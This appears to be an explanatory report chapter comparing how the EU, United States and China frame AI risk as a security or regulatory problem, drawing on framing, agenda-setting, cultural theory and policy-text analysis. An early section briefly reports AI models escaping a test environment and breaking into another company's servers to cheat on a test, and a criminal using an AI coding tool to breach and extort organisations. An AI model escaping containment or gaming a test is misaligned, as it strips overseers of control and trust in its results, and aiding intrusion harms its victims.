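# Public attention to AI risk and AI regulation across countries

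## What it means to frame AI risk as a security problem or a regulatory problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people when they malfunction, when someone misuses them, and when companies or governments deploy them carelessly. Observers often say that countries discuss these harms differently. In some countries, they say, politicians, journalists and experts speak mostly of technical faults, attackers and hostile states, and so treat AI risk as a problem for engineers and security agencies. In others, they speak mostly of rights, jobs and consumer protection, and so treat it as a problem for legislators and regulators. Researchers have looked for this difference in official documents, news coverage, internet searches and opinion surveys. It is still unclear how large the difference is and whether it comes from culture, policy, economic position or the habits of the press.

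### One attack, two descriptions

In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances to other hospitals, tell people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). That incident may not have involved AI, but criminals have already used AI against healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's Claude coding tool against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The tool harvested passwords, got into networks and helped decide which data to steal. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

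Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital has to turn patients away. A security specialist will probably describe this as an intrusion caused by a hostile person, a hole in the network and safeguards on the model that were too easy to bypass. In this view, the attacker is to blame, and the remedy is to find the hole, close it and watch for the next attempt. Anthropic responded to its own case in this way when it banned the accounts, built an automated screening tool and passed technical details of the attack to the authorities.

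A regulator can describe the same night as a failure of duty. In this view, patients lost care because a company sold a powerful product without checking it properly, and the remedy is a law that makes companies check. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. The Act's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, lists disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health among the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models. Under *Recital 115*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the model, should assess and reduce such risks and, if a serious incident happens anyway, report it to the European Commission and national authorities without undue delay.

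Experts disagreed along similar lines about a real case in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, who thought the system had carried out the hack "all by itself". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people at OpenAI had chosen to switch off safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting alone drew blame away from the company. Stronger containment seems the right response if the model's autonomy caused the break-in, while a bad management decision would suggest placing duties on the company.

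### Frames and their four functions

Communication researchers call such alternative descriptions frames. To frame an issue, as Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it, is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of the issue. Entman listed four things that a frame can do:

- define a problem
- diagnose its causes
- pass moral judgment on those who caused it
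- suggest remedies

One sentence may do several of these at once, and a text need not do all four.

Four frames recur in writing about AI. In the **technical-security frame**, AI risk consists of faults, misuse or loss of control that experts should find, test for and fix. In the **national-security frame**, it is a threat from rival states or hostile groups, which the state's security bodies should handle. In the **regulatory frame**, it is harm to people's rights, jobs or welfare that law and public oversight should prevent. The **competition frame** presents AI as a race between countries or companies that one's own side must not lose. Applied to the hospital, they come out roughly like this:

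| | Technical-security | National-security | Regulatory | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An intruder got past the defences of a network and a model | An enemy can disable hospitals | Patients lost care because of a company's product | Rivals have better AI for attack and defence |
| Cause | Weak software, weak safeguards | A hostile state's aims and growing abilities | Release without proper checks | Slow development at home |
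| Blame | The attacker, and whoever left the hole open | The hostile state or group | The provider, perhaps also the hospital | Those who hold domestic developers back |
| Remedy | Testing, repairs, monitoring | Intelligence work, cyber defence, export controls | Legal duties, incident reports, penalties | More investment, fewer restrictions |

Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The patient's claim to compensation hardly appears in the technical account of the hospital attack, and the attacker hardly appears in the regulatory one.

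Entman's main evidence that such choices affect judgment was a 1984 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose the same option when it was described as 400 deaths. An experiment with a single artificial choice cannot show how strongly months of news coverage affect opinion about AI, but it is a reason to read the wording of any survey question carefully.

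The technical-security and national-security frames should be treated separately, although studies often group both under "security". Both deal with attacks, and the same organisation may handle both. Besides the data thief, Anthropic's 2025 account described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies and so earn money for their government. The company responded to each case in much the same way, by closing accounts, improving detection and informing the authorities. The two cases differ more for a government, because better testing of models would help against the thief, while the North Korean scheme is also a matter of sanctions and foreign policy. If a country's officials often talk about AI "security", a researcher still needs to find out whether they want more laboratory tests or a harder line against a rival state. Political scientists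 use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. The term fits the national-security frame much better than it fits routine software testing.

The two frames can also coexist in a single law. The AI Act is the standard example of regulation, but it covers technical security too. *Recital 114*, another of the Act's explanatory passages, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and to protect the model against cyberattack.

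China, by contrast, regulates AI heavily in the name of security. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is a draft Chinese national standard, translated into English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The translators note that the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aims to stop AI systems from producing content to which the Communist Party objects, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The final version, which CSET also translated, adds much more on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, which is also a concern of EU regulators. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Even if that judgment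 is right, the standard is still regulation, so classifying countries under either "security" or "regulation" would hide how China combines the two.

### Agenda-setting and salience

Framing concerns how people present an issue, while **salience** is the attention the issue gets compared with other issues at a given time. (Entman used "salience" more narrowly, for how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience.) **Agenda-setting** is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and governments think important.

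*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) was an early test of this idea. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate, what the government should concentrate on. They also sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes into 15 categories. The weight that the media gave to the main campaign issues in their major stories correlated with the voters' ranking at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

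McCombs and Shaw did not claim to have proved the effect. They compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they could not show that any one reader had learned priorities from a particular newspaper. Editors may also have followed their readers, or both may have followed the candidates. Likewise, when coverage of AI risk and public worry rise together, the correlation alone does not show which rose first.

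Agenda-setting research studies which issues people think about, not what they conclude about them. Heavy coverage of AI risk could raise the issue's salience equally in two countries, even if journalists in one write about hackers and journalists in the other write about unfair dismissal by algorithm. Readers also do not automatically adopt the frames they see in the news. Entman distinguished between frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. Official documents provide evidence about communicators and news archives provide evidence about texts, while surveys come closest to measuring receivers' frames. Applying a finding about one of these to another requires further evidence.

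### When one word covers both safety and security

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, but English has two. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) proposed distinguishing them by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack. They use the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob to show why the two need different tools. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob can detect the damage with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. But an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum, so Bob needs a code that depends on a secret key.

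Even English speakers do not reliably distinguish "safety" from "security". Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use as a safety matter. The technical-security frame defined above therefore covers both accidents and attacks.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), complains that "AI safety", "AI security", "functional safety" and "cybersecurity" are all expressed with this same root, and proposes that engineers use another word, *anbao* (安保), for security. Zhao's complaint is that Chinese researchers have to explain the difference each time, not that they are unaware of it. Compound words often make the meaning clear. For example, *wangluo anquan* means cybersecurity. In politics, *anquan* has a broader meaning. According to the glossary entry Decoding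 China's *Security*, *guojia anquan* means both national security and state security, and the latter includes protecting the Party's hold on power.

The German word *Sicherheit* can mean safety, security or certainty, according to GermanNow's dictionary entry. The German title of an overview document from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, calls for *sicherer* use of AI. The English page translates this as "secure", but a few lines later it uses "safety- and security-critical" to describe the areas in which AI systems operate.

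The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose between them where the original writer did not. The title of the draft Chinese standard contains *anquan* twice, and CSET's translators rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which excerpts a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI, mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in a passage on "security" issues, where most English writers would have used "safety". Counting the word "security" in that translation would therefore overstate the Chinese text's concern with security.

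Survey answers and search records are both hard to interpret because people can use the same term for different risks. A Chinese respondent who reports worry about AI *anquan* may be thinking of accidents, hackers, leaked data or social disorder. The English term "AI safety" covers a narrower range of concerns, though its meaning also varies. Survey designers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about a specific harm, such as an attack on a hospital, but researchers analysing old documents or search records have to work with the words people used.

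### The attention ratio, and what it leaves out

To compare places of very different size, it helps to have a measure that does not depend on how many people live there or how many newspapers they have. The **attention ratio** is attention to AI risk divided by attention to AI regulation in the same place and period:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to AI risk}}{\text{attention to AI regulation}}$$

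The ratio of newspaper articles on AI risk to those on AI regulation measures the balance of attention but not its volume. A country with 300 articles on risk and 100 on regulation in a year has a ratio of 3, as does a country with 30 and 10. The ratio can rise because people became more interested in risk or because they lost interest in regulation, so reports should include both counts. It also doesn't show whether coverage frames AI risk as a security problem or a regulatory one, since an article on AI risk may be about job losses, which belong to the regulatory frame.

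Translation can badly distort the ratio of risk searches to regulation searches. Suppose people in two countries make identical searches: 40 about AI accidents, 40 about attacks on AI systems and 20 about AI regulation. If the English term "AI safety" captures only the searches about accidents, the ratio is 40/20, or 2. If a Chinese term built on *anquan* also captures the searches about attacks, the ratio is 80/20, or 4. The second public then looks twice as preoccupied with risk only because the Chinese term is broader.

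Attention also differs from concern and from support for regulation. A bank's compliance officer may look up the AI Act every week without worrying about AI, while someone who fears losing a job to AI may never search for it. Concern does not necessarily mean support for new law, because a worried person may distrust the government that would enforce it, and someone who isn't worried may still want AI to meet the same standards as any other product. Question wording also affects how much support a poll finds. Entman cites American polling on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

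*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often used perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as if they were interchangeable. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Of the studies reviewed, 28.3 percent dealt with the United States and 8.4 percent with China, while only 10.4 percent compared several countries. Much international comparison therefore relies on piecing together national studies that asked different questions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) distinguishes the intensity of news coverage, or how visible an issue is, from its resonance, or how relevant the public thinks the issue is.

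### The usual picture of three models

Most comparisons start from a simple division in which the EU makes rules, the United States relies on markets, and China relies on the state. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) develops this division. In its account, EU institutions treat AI dangers as possible violations of rights and legal order, and respond by classifying systems and checking them before sale. American policymakers treat the dangers as probabilities to manage sector by sector without slowing innovation too much. Chinese authorities treat them as challenges to social stability and national development. Europe's role as rule-maker is partly deliberate, since EU policymakers meant the AI Act to serve as a model for other countries, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. The report nonetheless found the Act's coverage of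 malicious use uneven.

The map is a claim to test. It summarises what governments write, and Guo and Zhang drew their evidence from policy texts of 2023 to 2025, so it may fit officials better than journalists or the public. If it also holds for whole societies, we should expect Europeans to give regulation a larger share of their attention than Americans or Chinese people do, and so to have a lower attention ratio. We should expect American debate to focus on performance, cost and competition. We should also expect Chinese respondents to connect AI risk with social order more often than people elsewhere, even when the question names a specific harm and avoids the word *anquan*.

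## Why countries might frame AI risk differently

If Europeans do give AI regulation a larger share of their attention than Americans do, as is usually assumed, the gap could come from people's values, legal tradition, politicians' warnings about enemies, Europe's shortage of large AI companies, or newspapers' general habits in covering any subject. The cause matters because a difference that comes from deep-seated values should last for decades, while one that depends on who owns the leading AI companies could disappear within a few years.

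### Worldviews and the choice of dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people do not simply fear whatever is most likely to hurt them. In one of their examples, retold in the New York Review of Books that September, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning to worry about and act on.

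Douglas and Wildavsky thought that a group picks out the dangers that help it to hold together and to blame those who break its rules. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that drinking milk too soon after eating vegetables would harm the cows. The belief kept them apart from their farming neighbours, who ate vegetables and so could not safely own cattle.

Douglas classified ways of life on two scales to predict which people would fear which risks, as Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, from individualism to solidarity. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or family decides who may do what, from equality to hierarchy. Egalitarians who value solidarity distrust commerce, so they readily believe that industry is dangerous. Individualists doubt warnings about industry because these would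 lead to restrictions on business. Hierarchists doubt them too, because they imply that the people in charge are incompetent.

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about pollution and nuclear power, but their reasoning extends to AI. It implies that egalitarians would prefer the regulatory frame and individualists would prefer the competition frame. Hierarchists would prefer the national-security frame, because Douglas and Wildavsky argue that people in hierarchies look for danger in foreign politics and in disorder at home. A country's usual frame would then depend on which worldview is most common or most powerful there.

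Some data fit this. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) reports a survey of 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Worry about a foreign attack on the United States rose with belief in hierarchy (a correlation of 0.39) and fell slightly with egalitarianism (−0.15). Worry about the dangers of technology rose with egalitarianism (0.36).

Sjöberg was nonetheless a critic of the theory. His survey of later studies, most of them European, found that worldviews explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how large people judged various risks to be, or 7 percent after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. In Fresno, the worldview scales also correlated with people's worries in almost the same pattern as an ordinary liberal-conservative policy scale, so "worldview" may be largely another name for party politics. Kahan blames part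 of the poor record on the early questionnaires, which let the same person score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. His own scales place each person at a single point between the two, and he reports that they are reliable in American samples, which leaves open how well they work in Germany or China.

The theory is about groups within a society, so it can explain a gap between countries only if the countries have different mixes of worldviews. If worldviews do explain the gap, it should shrink when researchers compare people who share a worldview. If egalitarian Germans and egalitarian Americans disagreed about AI as much as Germans and Americans in general, worldviews would not be the reason.

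Countries may also worry about different AI risks simply because they face different ones. The New York Review of Books objected to the whole book on similar grounds, since industrial pollution really does make people ill, whereas vegetables in a herder's stomach do not make cows sick.

### National habits of judging technology

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, looks for culture in institutions instead of in individual values. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she defines her title term as the culturally specific ways in which the public expects a state to produce, test and use knowledge when it makes decisions.

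Jasanoff's best evidence comes from biotechnology. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. German law banned surrogacy and let doctors create only as many embryos as they would implant, never more than three, which avoided disputes over spare embryos. Americans tried out new kinds of surrogacy, and courts settled the disputes afterwards. Britain allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old, supervised by a specialist authority. Crops followed a similar pattern. The American government relied on existing laws and let companies sell modified crops, while Germany passed a law in 2004 that set up a national register and made growers pay for contaminating a neighbour's field. Jasanoff concluded that the market regulates innovation in the United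 States, experts regulate it in Britain and the law regulates it in Germany.

If these habits are stable, each country should treat AI much as it treated biotechnology. Germans would want a law that settles in advance what is allowed, the British would want a trusted body of experts, and Americans would leave customers and courts to deal with faults. If a country treated AI very differently from biotechnology, that would be evidence against her argument.

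Two of Jasanoff's own cases fit her theory awkwardly. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research, which seems at odds with American enthusiasm for trying things out. Jasanoff attributed the restriction to electoral calculation and said politicians sold the rhetoric of "life" to voters, which made this case another example of the market at work. British policy on modified crops was fairly permissive until 1996, when it emerged that government experts had been wrong about the danger of "mad cow" disease to humans. The public then turned against the crops. A theory that can accommodate both episodes is hard to refute. The British episode also suggests that a single scandal can change how much a public trusts experts. Jasanoff is wary of national stereotypes, and in a talk reported in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, she stressed that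 she was not trying to label the three countries.

Jasanoff's other concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, concerns the future. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, defines it as a form of social life and order that people imagine around a scientific or technological project. One of their examples is Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean biologist who faked celebrated results on cloned embryos. After he was exposed, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided that it had the home-grown technology to clone embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that many Koreans saw the research as part of the nation's economic future and judged the scandal accordingly.

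The history of nuclear power supports the idea that national visions of a technology shape responses to its dangers. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) describes an American state that presents itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, while South Korea pursues "atoms for development". The two countries reacted very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The example also weakens the usual picture of how countries approach AI, because the United States was the country that talked about control of nuclear power.

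### Precaution in Europe and the United States

Regulators can err by restricting a product that turns out to be harmless or by allowing one that turns out to be harmful. The precautionary principle is meant to reduce the second kind of error by letting officials act while the evidence is still uncertain. A regulator who fears allowing harm will want companies to prove safety before they sell, which suits the regulatory frame. One who fears needless restriction will ask for tests and measurements before restricting a product, which is closer to the technical-security frame.

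David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks that Europe and America swapped places. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book, he wrote that American rules on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs were generally the stricter ones between 1960 and 1990. Since about 1990, the European Union has more often been stricter, for instance on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and cosmetics. Vogel gave three causes:

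- Public alarm about risks became louder and more frequent in Europe than in America.
- Regulation divided American politicians by party, while European conservatives often continued to support it.
- American agencies and courts demanded more formal risk assessment, while the EU took up the precautionary principle after a series of failures that many people blamed on weak rules.

On this account, the EU should regulate most AI hazards earlier than the United States, and on weaker evidence.

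Vogel's critics object that his examples are famous ones. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled from the research literature. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter and 0 for a tie, then weighted the scores by how confident they were. The average over the whole period was very close to zero. Between the first five years and the last five, it moved towards Europe by only 0.06, equivalent to three of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

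Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. For 33 risks there was no difference at any time, although 12 of these were ties only because the researchers found no information. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to reviewers of both sides' books, added that just 5 percent of cases showed a true reversal from American to European strictness. In the critics' separate case studies, Europe had become more precautionary about modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco and terrorism. The critics also disputed Vogel's timing. American presidents had ordered cost-benefit analysis of new rules at least a decade before 1990, so its adoption cannot explain a change in that year.

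A random sample is the better guide to regulation as a whole. But Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk equal weight and compared written rules without checking enforcement. A shift confined to a few prominent hazards, the ones the public and the press discuss, would barely move their average. AI is certainly a prominent hazard, so Vogel's argument could be useful for understanding AI regulation even if it is wrong about regulation in general.

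The dispute gives little support to the idea that Europeans are cautious by nature or by ancient legal tradition. Wiener and colleagues point out that both books reject fixed national cultures of risk. To test the precaution argument on AI, researchers would need to list hazards such as hiring software, self-driving cars and AI-assisted hacking before looking at the laws, so that the best-known European rules don't bias the choice of hazards and therefore the result.

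### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, puts less weight on a country's traditions and more on who is speaking. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, someone with authority (the "securitizing actor") tells an audience that something valuable, often the nation (the "referent object"), faces a threat to its existence, then asks for measures that normal politics would not permit. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the threat is real.

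Imagine a defence minister who tells parliament that an enemy could use AI to shut down every hospital in the country, and who asks for power to take over AI companies in secret. Before parliament and the public agree, the minister has only made an attempt. And not all talk of security goes so far. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme with three ways of speaking:

| | What the speaker describes | What it justifies |
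|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct danger to survival, often from an enemy | Secrecy and exceptional powers |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins |
| Normal politics | A problem that government can manage | Trade-offs against other goods |

The minister's speech belongs in the top row and in the national-security frame. A proposal to test hospital software against attacks belongs in the middle row, and so do many regulations.

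Securitization can explain better than culture why frames change quickly and why one government uses several at once. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American agencies used threat talk or risk talk depending on the agency's job. Securitization also happens in Europe. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) describes a dispute over whether EU law should ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, to protect privacy, or make exceptions for the police.

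If the theory is right, national-security framing should increase after a hostile incident and be more common among defence officials than among trade officials in the same country. Exceptional measures should come only after the audience has accepted that the threat is real. If the level of threat talk stayed the same regardless of events or speakers, a cultural explanation would fit better.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as securitization. *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* deliberately uses the word loosely, for any case in which people put a security perspective ahead of others, such as rights or profits. Many ordinary cybersecurity rules would qualify by that standard. Under the stricter definition, a researcher has to show that an audience accepted the security claim, which a collection of speeches cannot show. Security talk also does not always lead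 to rivalry, since fear of an arms race can make governments keener on international agreements.

### Position in the AI economy

How a country frames AI risk may also depend on its interests. Strict rules cost companies money, and lax ones can give them an advantage over foreign competitors. A country that is home to the leading AI companies therefore has reason to resist rules written elsewhere and to describe AI as a race it must win. The EU can make foreign companies obey its rules as a condition of entering its huge market, and Vogel noted that many other countries already base their regulations on European ones. On this view, poorer countries put growth first because a distant danger from AI seems less pressing than jobs and investment now.

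The argument is plausible for the United States and the EU. For poorer countries, the closest precedent here is South Korea's "atoms for development", and one country's nuclear programme is weak evidence for a general claim about AI. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals with randomly varied features, could show whether people in poorer countries accept weaker safety rules in return for growth.

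Economic interests change faster than culture, so an explanation based on them is easier to test. If it is right, a country that gains a successful AI company should start to talk more about competition and less about regulation. Wealthy countries without such companies should pay the least attention to risk relative to regulation. If countries with similar incomes and AI industries still differ greatly, economic position cannot be the main cause.

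China does not fit the simple version of the theory, in which leading AI powers favour growth over restrictions, because it is a leading AI power that regulates AI heavily at home. Leading powers may object only to rules that other countries write, but then the theory would explain little about domestic regulation. Causation could also run the other way, since strict regulation may be one reason a country has few large AI companies. The theory also predicts that the richest AI powers and the poorest countries will both argue for growth over restrictions, though for different reasons, so a researcher who finds such arguments still has to work out the motive.

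### Press habits

Journalists in some countries may write more negatively about everything, because bad news sells, because they see it as their job to expose failure, or because no censor stops them. Readers there would see more alarming stories about AI even if journalists treated it like any other topic. *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, 2025) reports that most media organisations in China belong to the state and that journalists there have to be careful with foreign researchers. A positive Chinese article about AI may therefore reflect constraints on the press more than its readers' views.

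Researchers can test whether general press habits explain a difference in AI coverage by comparing AI stories with other stories in the same newspapers. Suppose 60 percent of AI articles are negative in country A and 35 percent in country B, while 58 percent of all other articles are negative in A and 33 percent in B. AI coverage is then only two percentage points more negative than other coverage in each country, so those habits account for the whole 25-point gap. The explanation fails if a large gap remains after subtracting each country's share of negative articles on other topics.

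Even if this explanation passes, it accounts for the tone of coverage much better than the choice of frame. Jasanoff gives an example from 1997, when a British widow, Diane Blood, won permission to have a child with her dead husband's sperm, though only by going abroad for the treatment. Both the *Daily Telegraph* and the *International Herald Tribune* reported it as a victory, but the *Telegraph* presented it as a fight to bear her husband's child, while the *Herald Tribune* headline was about a court case and a right to use a spouse's sperm. A count of positive and negative articles would miss this difference. Jasanoff attributes it to British and American culture, though two headlines are too few to rule out the habits of those particular newspapers. Press habits may themselves be a product of culture or politics, in which case they would not be a separate cause.

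### Forty interviews in three countries

For a study in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Richter and her co-authors conducted 40 interviews with people who work on AI, asking what future they expected from it. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for the visions that dominated in each country. They found interviewees through direct messages, their own networks and recommendations from other interviewees.

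| | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Universities | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Media | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 10 |

German respondents described a race for "sovereignty", in which Germany and Europe would stay relevant through well-regulated innovation. They also described AI as a tool that humans must control, and cooperation across sectors and borders as the way to compete. Industry often wanted more specific and less restrictive rules. One interviewee suspected that large companies supported regulation because they could afford to comply with it.

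In the United States, respondents described a vision of AI as a race for global dominance, which they attributed mainly to government and industry. In another vision, AI was the key technology of the future and Silicon Valley companies were central to regulating it. Academics, journalists, campaigners and some industry researchers opposed the hype. They called AI a tool and wanted rules that held particular people accountable for harm.

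Chinese respondents saw AI as a trustworthy remedy for inequality, an ageing population and crime. But they also worried that China was a "stumbling" superpower that lacked advanced chips and genuine breakthroughs, and they criticised the technology industry for chasing quick profits. One respondent said people were less concerned about privacy because strong laws and crackdowns on internet crime had made them trust companies with their data. Several idealised Western regulation, and some called the EU's data protection law a "perfect protocol".

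These answers do not favour one explanation. The idea of a race and a fear of being left behind appeared in all three countries, which fits the economic explanation. German talk of European values and American talk of being number one seem more cultural. Within the United States and Germany, people inside and outside industry often disagreed, which a single national culture does not easily explain. If respect for the law reduces worry in China, as the interviewee thought, low concern and strong regulation can go together.

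Richter and colleagues interviewed forty experts, which cannot show what the public thinks, and they did not set out to measure that. Experts who agree to talk about AI, or whom a colleague recommends, may also differ from other experts. The article lists government among its sectors, but its breakdown of interviewees has no government category, so much of what it reports about official visions may come from people outside government. The interviewees also included no Chinese journalists or campaigners, which makes the comparison more uneven because journalists and campaigners were among those who criticised the race in the United States. The sample is also very small. Even if the ten Chinese interviewees had been a random sample of the population, a view held by five of them could be held by anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent of Chinese people.

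### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes may operate at once, and some lead to the same prediction for the United States or the EU. Their predictions differ more when a researcher compares similar people, other technologies or different years.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | National gaps shrink among people with the same worldview | Surveys of values and AI concerns in several countries |
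| National habits | A country handles AI as it handled earlier technologies | Laws, official documents and news about several technologies |
| Precaution | The EU regulates most AI hazards earlier and on weaker evidence | Yearly scores for rules on a random sample of AI hazards |
| Securitization | Threat talk depends on speakers and events, and exceptional measures follow acceptance | Dated speeches, laws and opinion polls |
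| Economic position | Frames change when a country gains or loses leading AI companies | Policy and news over time, with data on income and industry; conjoint experiments |
| Press habits | Gaps in tone vanish after subtracting the tone of other news | News archives on AI and unrelated subjects |

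## How governments describe AI risk in official documents

Laws, strategies and government speeches are the main evidence for the three-model picture of Europe, America and China. Guo and Zhang based their version on a computer analysis of such texts and published many of their counts, so readers can check how well the wording of the texts supports it.

### Mapping words that appear together

Guo and Zhang collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025. These included laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive documents such as President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and strategic statements such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang do not say how many documents they collected. They used semantic network analysis, a method that maps which terms tend to appear near one another.

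Each term is a point on the map, or node, and a line connects terms that often appear together. To find these connections, a program moves a window of 15 words along the text and records which terms are inside it. Fixed expressions such as "high risk" count as one word. Guo and Zhang scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

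P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

In the EU texts, "safety" appeared in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975 and both in 715. The published scores imply about 7,450 windows in total, so the two words would have appeared together in about 213 by chance. The actual number was more than three times as high, which gives a score of 0.517. The AI Act alone has many times more than 7,450 words, so the program must have removed most ordinary words first. A window of 15 remaining terms can therefore cover a long passage, and two terms in it may have little to do with each other.

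Guo and Zhang also ranked terms by degree centrality, the share of other terms on the map that a term connects to, and by eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected terms. They used eigenvector centrality to find the mechanisms through which each government acts. The degree scores are consistent with maps of 50 terms each, where a term can have at most 49 connections.

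| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connections | "high risk" (18 of 49) | "risk" (19 of 49) | *anquan*, safety or security (14 of 49) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | education, employment, finance | synthetic generation, labelling, content |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | health, security | robustness, reliability | stability, evaluation |

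Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three govern different things under the same name, so an international agreement on "AI safety" would not bring their procedures closer together.

### "Safety" in three sets of documents

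The European result is the best supported. The EU texts use "health" 83 times, and nearly three-quarters of the windows of text that contain it also contain "safety". Guo and Zhang compare this pairing with older EU product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. "Fundamental rights" appears in about a third of the windows that contain "safety", and "risk" in about half.

The American result, that Americans understand safety as an engineering property, is much weaker because it depends on one or two sentences. The window moves one word at a time, so a term that occurs once falls into exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in 15 windows, so each seems to occur only once in the American texts, near the word "safety". NPMI tends to give high scores to rare words like these. "Robustness" appeared in 5 percent of the American windows that contained "safety",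 compared with 8.7 percent of the European ones. "Harm" appeared in more than half of the American "safety" windows.

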